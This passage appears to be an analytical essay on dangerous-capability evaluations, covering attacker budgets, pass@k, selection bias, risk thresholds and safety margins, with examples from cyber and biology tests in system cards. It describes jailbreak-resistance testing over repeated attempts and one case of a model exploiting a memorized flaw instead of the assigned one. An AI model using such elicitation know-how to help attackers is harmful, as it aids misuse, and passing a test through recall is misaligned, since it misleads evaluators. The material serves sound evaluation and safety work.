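The model and the attacker's budget stay the same, but the chance of success rises almost sixfold. If an evaluator set k at 100 to represent this attacker and still used 100 three years later, they would be representing an attacker with only $125.

A limit on the length of each attempt also becomes outdated, because newer models can make good use of more tokens. If the price of a token halves but an attacker makes each attempt ten times as long, an attempt costs five times as much. The attacker can then afford fewer attempts, though each is more likely to succeed. The evaluator should therefore keep the attacker's resources fixed and recalculate the best split between longer attempts and more attempts.

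How far ahead the evaluator should look depends on whether the developer can still restrict the model. For a hosted model, the assumed budget needs to cover only the period until the next test. The European code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, and lets developers trigger them based on time or the computing power used to run the model, among other things. A large fall in prices could be another trigger.

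For an open-weight model, the evaluator has to consider prices for as long as people might use the copies. If prices halve every year and a model stays in use for five years, the same money will buy 32 times as many attempts by the end as at release. Price forecasts are uncertain, and forecasts of better scaffolds are even more so. NIST suggests a safety margin for what attackers may learn after release, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

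The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. If they also publish the price they paid, the date, and which attacker's resources they assumed, readers can redo the calculation when prices change.

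## Which quantity should a risk threshold track?

A threshold of 15% is incomplete until the developer says what the percentage measures. It could be the share of tasks that one configuration solves on a single attempt, the share that it solves within 50 attempts, or the chance that a particular kind of attacker succeeds against a particular kind of target. The same model can be below 15% on one of these and far above it on another.

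Suppose the 50 configurations in the running example have an average score of 8%, and their true rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner's observed score of 17% then corresponds to a true rate of about 13%. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 tasks have at least one success among their 50 attempts, and that people who read the transcripts confirmed all of these successes. The developer chose a threshold of 15% because it wants stronger safeguards once an attacker has at least that chance of succeeding at a typical target.

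### The raw maximum as a cautious bound

One argument for comparing the raw 17% with the threshold is that it seems better for a score to be too high than too low. Needless safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, but a missed danger could kill people. The raw maximum also requires no extra runs. On average over many searches, it is at least as high as the true rate of the best configuration tried, so it is a kind of upper bound.

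However, it is a bound only on the search that the evaluator ran. An intelligence service might try 5,000 configurations of similar quality on 1,000 practice tasks each, and could expect to end up with one whose true rate is above 18%. At $10 an attempt, this would cost $50 million, although dropping weak configurations early would make it much cheaper. The evaluator's 17% therefore underestimates what this attacker could expect to achieve, even though it is about 4 points above the true rate of the evaluator's winning configuration.

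The amount of caution also depends on how widely the evaluator searched. If the evaluator had tried only 5 configurations, the highest score would have averaged about 12.7%, below the threshold, for exactly the same model. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could simply search less. (The winner's held-out rate has this weakness too, since it would fall from 13% to about 10.6%, so either rule needs a minimum search.)

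The raw maximum works better as a screen. If an evaluator searches harder than any relevant attacker could and the raw maximum is still far below the threshold, there is little reason to spend money estimating how much of it was luck.

### The winner's held-out rate

The held-out rate does not rise merely because an evaluator tried more random seeds, so it allows a fairer comparison between searches of different sizes. It also fits the case of an attacker who gets only one chance and has to choose a configuration beforehand.

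The objection is that many attackers get more than one chance. In the example, the model succeeded within 50 attempts on 60% of the tasks. For someone who can reset the target and recognise a success, 13% is too low by a factor of more than four.

This objection applies to counting a single attempt, not to using fresh tasks. An evaluator can measure the winner's pass@50 on fresh tasks, which removes the luck of selection but keeps the retries an attacker would make.

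### Pass@k at the attacker's budget

Pass@k comes closest to measuring what a risk analyst wants to know, whether an attacker with given resources will succeed at least once. The difficulty is choosing k. According to Wei and colleagues, the British and American government institutes used 10 attempts when they tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI reported pass@12 for o3, and Anthropic used 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 10% chance of success on every task would score 65% with 10 attempts, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30.

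OpenAI calculated pass@12 for o3 from 16 attempts. If exactly one of the 16 attempts at a task succeeds, the standard estimate of pass@12 is 75%, because three-quarters of all possible groups of 12 include that attempt. If all 16 attempts fail but the judge mistakenly marks one as a success, the task would therefore count as three-quarters solved in the total.

Models compared at the same k may also have used different token budgets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports first-attempt success rates of 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Within four attempts, the rates are 99.2% and 68.7%, a gap of about 30 points. But Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol, so four attempts by Astra used roughly as many tokens as one by Sol. At that equal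 budget, the gap is about 43 points (99.2% versus 55.9%).

A developer can limit the arbitrariness by choosing the attacker's budget before seeing any results, then dividing that budget by the cost of an attempt to get k. The choice of attacker is still a judgement, but others can at least see it and dispute it.

### The whole capability curve

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report success as a function of computing power instead of at one fixed budget. They argue that both ends of the curve matter, because the high end indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve and the low end indicates how accessible the capability is to people with fewer resources. Readers can look up the point that matches the attacker they worry about.

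Developers already publish some results in this form. OpenAI reports success rate as a function of output tokens on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known software flaws that a model has to turn into working attacks. It also plots how Astra's resistance to jailbreaking changes with the number of attempts. The model counts as having resisted only if it never gives unsafe help in any of them, so the resistance rate is one minus the attacker's pass@k.

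A developer has to decide in advance at which point on the curve it will act. For example, it could require stronger safeguards if an attacker with $10,000 would have a 15% chance of success. The threshold has to include a budget because many rising curves pass 15% somewhere. Without one, the developer could cite the success rate at a small budget while its critics cite the rate at a large one.

A law could set such a point too. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 is a partial precedent. According to Wei and colleagues, it also covered modified versions of a model if the further training used no more than a specified amount of computing.

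The full curve is therefore the best of the four quantities to publish, and a point on it chosen in advance is the best basis for a decision. Held-out tasks and pass@k are ways to measure that point correctly.

### What developers count in cyber tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both used ExploitBench in September 2026, but they combined the attempts differently. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a program checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

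Astra scored 100% on a test in which OpenAI made five attempts per flaw and gave full credit if any of them reached the final stage. If none did, OpenAI counted every achievement made in at least one attempt, so the score could be higher than any single attempt would have earned.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an average of 11.80 achievements per attempt. The average rose to 12.61 when the scaffold prompted the model to continue after stopping early. Across both conditions, the model reached the final stage in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Anthropic also gives a score pooled over three of the five attempts, chosen at random, which avoids favouring lucky ones.

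A model that succeeds in 54% of its runs could succeed on anywhere from 54% to 98% of the flaws if one success in five runs is enough to count. The exact figure depends on how much the flaws differ in difficulty, so it would be a mistake to compare 54% with 100%.

Even with the same rule, the 100% would be hard to interpret. OpenAI thinks Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra's reported score on that version was 39.0%. The two scores may not count partial progress in the same way, but a gap this large suggests that using tasks the model hasn't seen matters at least as much as the choice of k.

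Neither company compares these scores with a numerical threshold for cyber risk. Under one of the two conditions in OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This condition doesn't specify a number of attempts or a cost, so in effect it counts the systems a model can break into at least once.

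OpenAI's strongest evidence for that condition came from a few long runs. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and human experts supervised it without giving it ideas. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours on a build that lacked some of the usual defences, then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate run, it took over an operating system within 12 hours.

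These successes count because experts confirmed them against real, current software, but we can't infer from them how often such a run succeeds. The testing company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved nine of ten longer scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. OpenAI classified the model as Critical despite this mixed evidence.

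OpenAI had begun to act before it was sure. Almost four weeks before the release, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. This works as a margin, even without a number, because the developer treats the threshold as crossed until the evidence shows otherwise.

Anthropic uses two tiers of cyber risk. In the higher one, a model conducts whole operations autonomously and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier because it had not yet seen such methods, but it added safeguards to the public version.

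In 2025, Google DeepMind used 10 to 50 parallel attempts in its hacking tests. The Future of Life Institute lists two ways in which the company also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine-learning research: 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so the two can be compared at an equal budget. For the company's chemical and biological tests, the institute lists only prompt engineering. It found no information on elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

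### What they count in biology tests

Biology tests more often have numerical reference scores, most of them based on how human experts perform. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates its score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
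|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changes the outcome only on the test of hands-on knowledge, which has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered 16. It got 86% of the other 44 right. If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, the model would have passed the 80% mark even without the generous assumption. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as having reached the High level.

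For the more serious Critical level, OpenAI tested both the released model and a version trained not to refuse. On one protein task, it reported the higher of their scores, 0.40 and 0.35, against a mark of 0.60. Picking the better of two equally good versions inflates a score by about half a standard error, so this choice matters little here unless the scores are extremely noisy.

Anthropic uses the same virology questions but sets its mark at 22.1%, the experts' average score, while OpenAI uses an estimate of the 80th percentile. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so it would pass either mark. On two longer virology tasks, where the mark is 0.80, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

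Anthropic's choice between an average and a maximum matters more in a test of biological sequence design. Anthropic compared the average of the model's eight attempts with the scores of 57 people. To meet the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds, the model's average must exceed the top person's score. One attempt beat the top person at predicting how sequences would function, but the average did not.

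The top score among 57 people is the best of many attempts, so luck has probably raised it. Anthropic requires the model's average score to exceed it, which sets a high threshold. Comparing it with the best of eight attempts by the model would be fairer. If the model's attempts had been only as good as those of randomly chosen participants, the best of eight would have beaten the best of the 57 people only 12% of the time.

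For misuse, though, the best of eight matters only if the user has spare measurements with which to pick it out.

In another test, on the protein shells of harmless viruses, Anthropic gave the model eight attempts under each of five conditions. Anthropic applied the threshold to the average score in one named condition, so it could not change the result by choosing among the five.

### Which errors does the margin cover?

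Developers add margins because their tests may underestimate a model's capability. A developer might believe serious danger begins at a success rate of 20% and set its threshold at 15%, leaving 5 points for better scaffolds that appear after release. If the winner's true rate is 13%, an attacker with those scaffolds would reach about 18%, still below 20%, so the developer would be right not to apply the threshold's safeguards yet.

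If the same developer compares the raw 17% with its threshold, it will apply the safeguards. The lower threshold and the inflated score together create a margin of about 9 points instead of 5. The developer may want a margin that large, but it should choose one deliberately, because the 4 points from selection are unrelated to how much scaffolds will improve.

Those 4 points are also unreliable. If the evaluator expanded the test from 100 tasks to 1,000, the winner's score would exceed its true rate by only about half a point. A developer that had relied on the inflation to compensate for weak elicitation would lose almost all of that margin by improving its test.

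When OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology evaluations, the score can be too high or too low, so it is not a bound on capability in either direction. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs might get more out of the model. It calls a score that counts refusals as successes a conservative upper bound. Each description accounts for only one source of error. If Astra scores 45.4% on published protocols when refusals count as correct, further training could still raise its score above the 54% mark.

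A developer should therefore state which errors its margin covers and correct for the others before comparing a score with the threshold. Retesting on held-out tasks can remove the upward bias from picking the best score, a second judge can reduce false successes, and testing a version of the model without refusals can show capabilities that refusals hide. The margin can then cover what nobody can measure yet, such as better scaffolds, lower prices and attackers with unexpected skills.

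Some of that margin is easier to express as a budget than in percentage points. If the attacker of concern has $10,000, the developer could apply the threshold to the success rate at $100,000. If prices halved every year and nothing else changed, this tenfold margin would last a little over three years. It would also add a lot to the score when success rises steeply with spending and almost nothing when the curve is flat, as a margin for future spending should.

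The term "safety margin" can also refer to safeguards. Anthropic uses a "wider safety margin" for the public version of its model, meaning that its filters block some harmless or borderline cyber requests, which hinders some users with legitimate work. This kind of margin makes the safeguards stricter but does not correct a capability score.

### Putting a price on both mistakes

The case of an attacker with one irreversible attempt shows how these costs can affect the decision. This attacker will use the evaluator's winning configuration, and the developer considers the model dangerous if that configuration's true success rate is above 15%. Needless safeguards would cost $10 million, and a missed danger would cost $90 million on average. For simplicity, this example assumes that the safeguards remove the danger completely.

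If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, leaving out the safeguards costs q × $90 million on average, and adding them costs (1 − q) × $10 million. The two are equal when q is 10%. In general, the developer should add safeguards when:

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

In the running example, the winner's true rate is about 13%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so there is a 16% chance that the rate is above 15%. The expected loss is about $14 million without safeguards and about $8 million with them, so the developer should add them.

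If a missed danger cost $40 million instead, the break-even probability would be 20%, and the same evidence would favour leaving the safeguards out. Someone who compared 17% with the threshold would add safeguards in both cases, and someone who compared 13% would add them in neither, because both comparisons ignore the costs. The estimate of the rate should be as accurate as possible, and any caution should be built into the costs, where people can see and dispute it.

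The developer could also pay for more evidence. Running the winner on 100 fresh tasks would cost about $1,000, at $10 an attempt. If a missed danger costs $90 million, a score of 12% or lower would bring the probability of danger below 10% and reverse the decision. The test has about a 45% chance of producing such a score and so avoiding a large expense.

A test of this size is much less useful when the danger is catastrophic. If a missed danger cost $990 million, the break-even probability would be 1%. To clear the model, the winner would have to score about 5% or lower on the fresh tasks, which would happen only about 3% of the time. A developer might therefore reasonably add safeguards when it merely cannot rule out a dangerous capability. To justify leaving them out at such high stakes, it would need far more tasks or a different kind of evidence.

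### Matching the quantity to the attacker

The table applies the 15% threshold to four situations. The last row treats the 100 tasks as laboratory tasks with the same scores.

| Situation | Quantity to compare with the threshold | Running example | Above 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with a reliable verifier | Pass@k, with k set by the attacker's budget | 60% for 50 attempts | Yes |
| One irreversible attempt | Held-out rate of the winner | About 13% | Probably not |
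| State-level searcher with one attempt | Held-out rate after a much larger search, read from the high end of the curve | Above 18% | Yes |
| Success that is slow or hard to recognise, as in laboratory biology | Success rate of a single attempt by a realistic user, together with trials and expert review | 8% with an ordinary configuration, about 13% with the winner | The score cannot settle it |

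An attacker who can retry crosses the threshold easily, in fewer than 50 attempts. If the 400 successes in the 5,000 attempts were spread evenly over the 60 tasks with a success, an attacker would have about a 21% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task within three attempts, for $30. An uneven spread would lower this chance, but the evaluator can calculate the actual chance from the results already collected.

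If the attacker has only one irreversible attempt, the best estimate is just below the threshold, and the developer has to weigh the remaining 16% chance as in the decision case. If the attacker could practise on a copy of the target, the estimate would move towards the one in the third row.

The figure for the state-level searcher assumes only more configurations and practice tasks. A state could also allow longer attempts or write better scaffolds, so its true rate might be well above 18%. Developers can rarely afford to run a search this large, so most of the safety margin should go on this estimate.

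For laboratory biology, the score captures only part of the risk, because it measures how often the model's written answers are right. The user would still have to notice the wrong ones and carry out the work. A user who can't tell good instructions from bad ones can expect 8% of the answers to be right on average, or 13% if someone publishes the winning prompt. Both rates are below the threshold.

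When experts used Mythos 5.1 to plan attacks in Anthropic's tests, the model made errors, including quantities that were off by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. Anthropic relied heavily on such findings when it decided that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons.

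Trials with people can also produce a misleading maximum. Anthropic had five teams plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help, two with specialists in plant disease and three with general biologists. The strongest general team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. If all five teams had been equally good, the best of the three general teams would have outscored at least one specialist team overall about 90% of the time. The result is consistent with the model having closed the gap in expertise, but many more teams would be needed to tell whether it closed the gap or only narrowed it.
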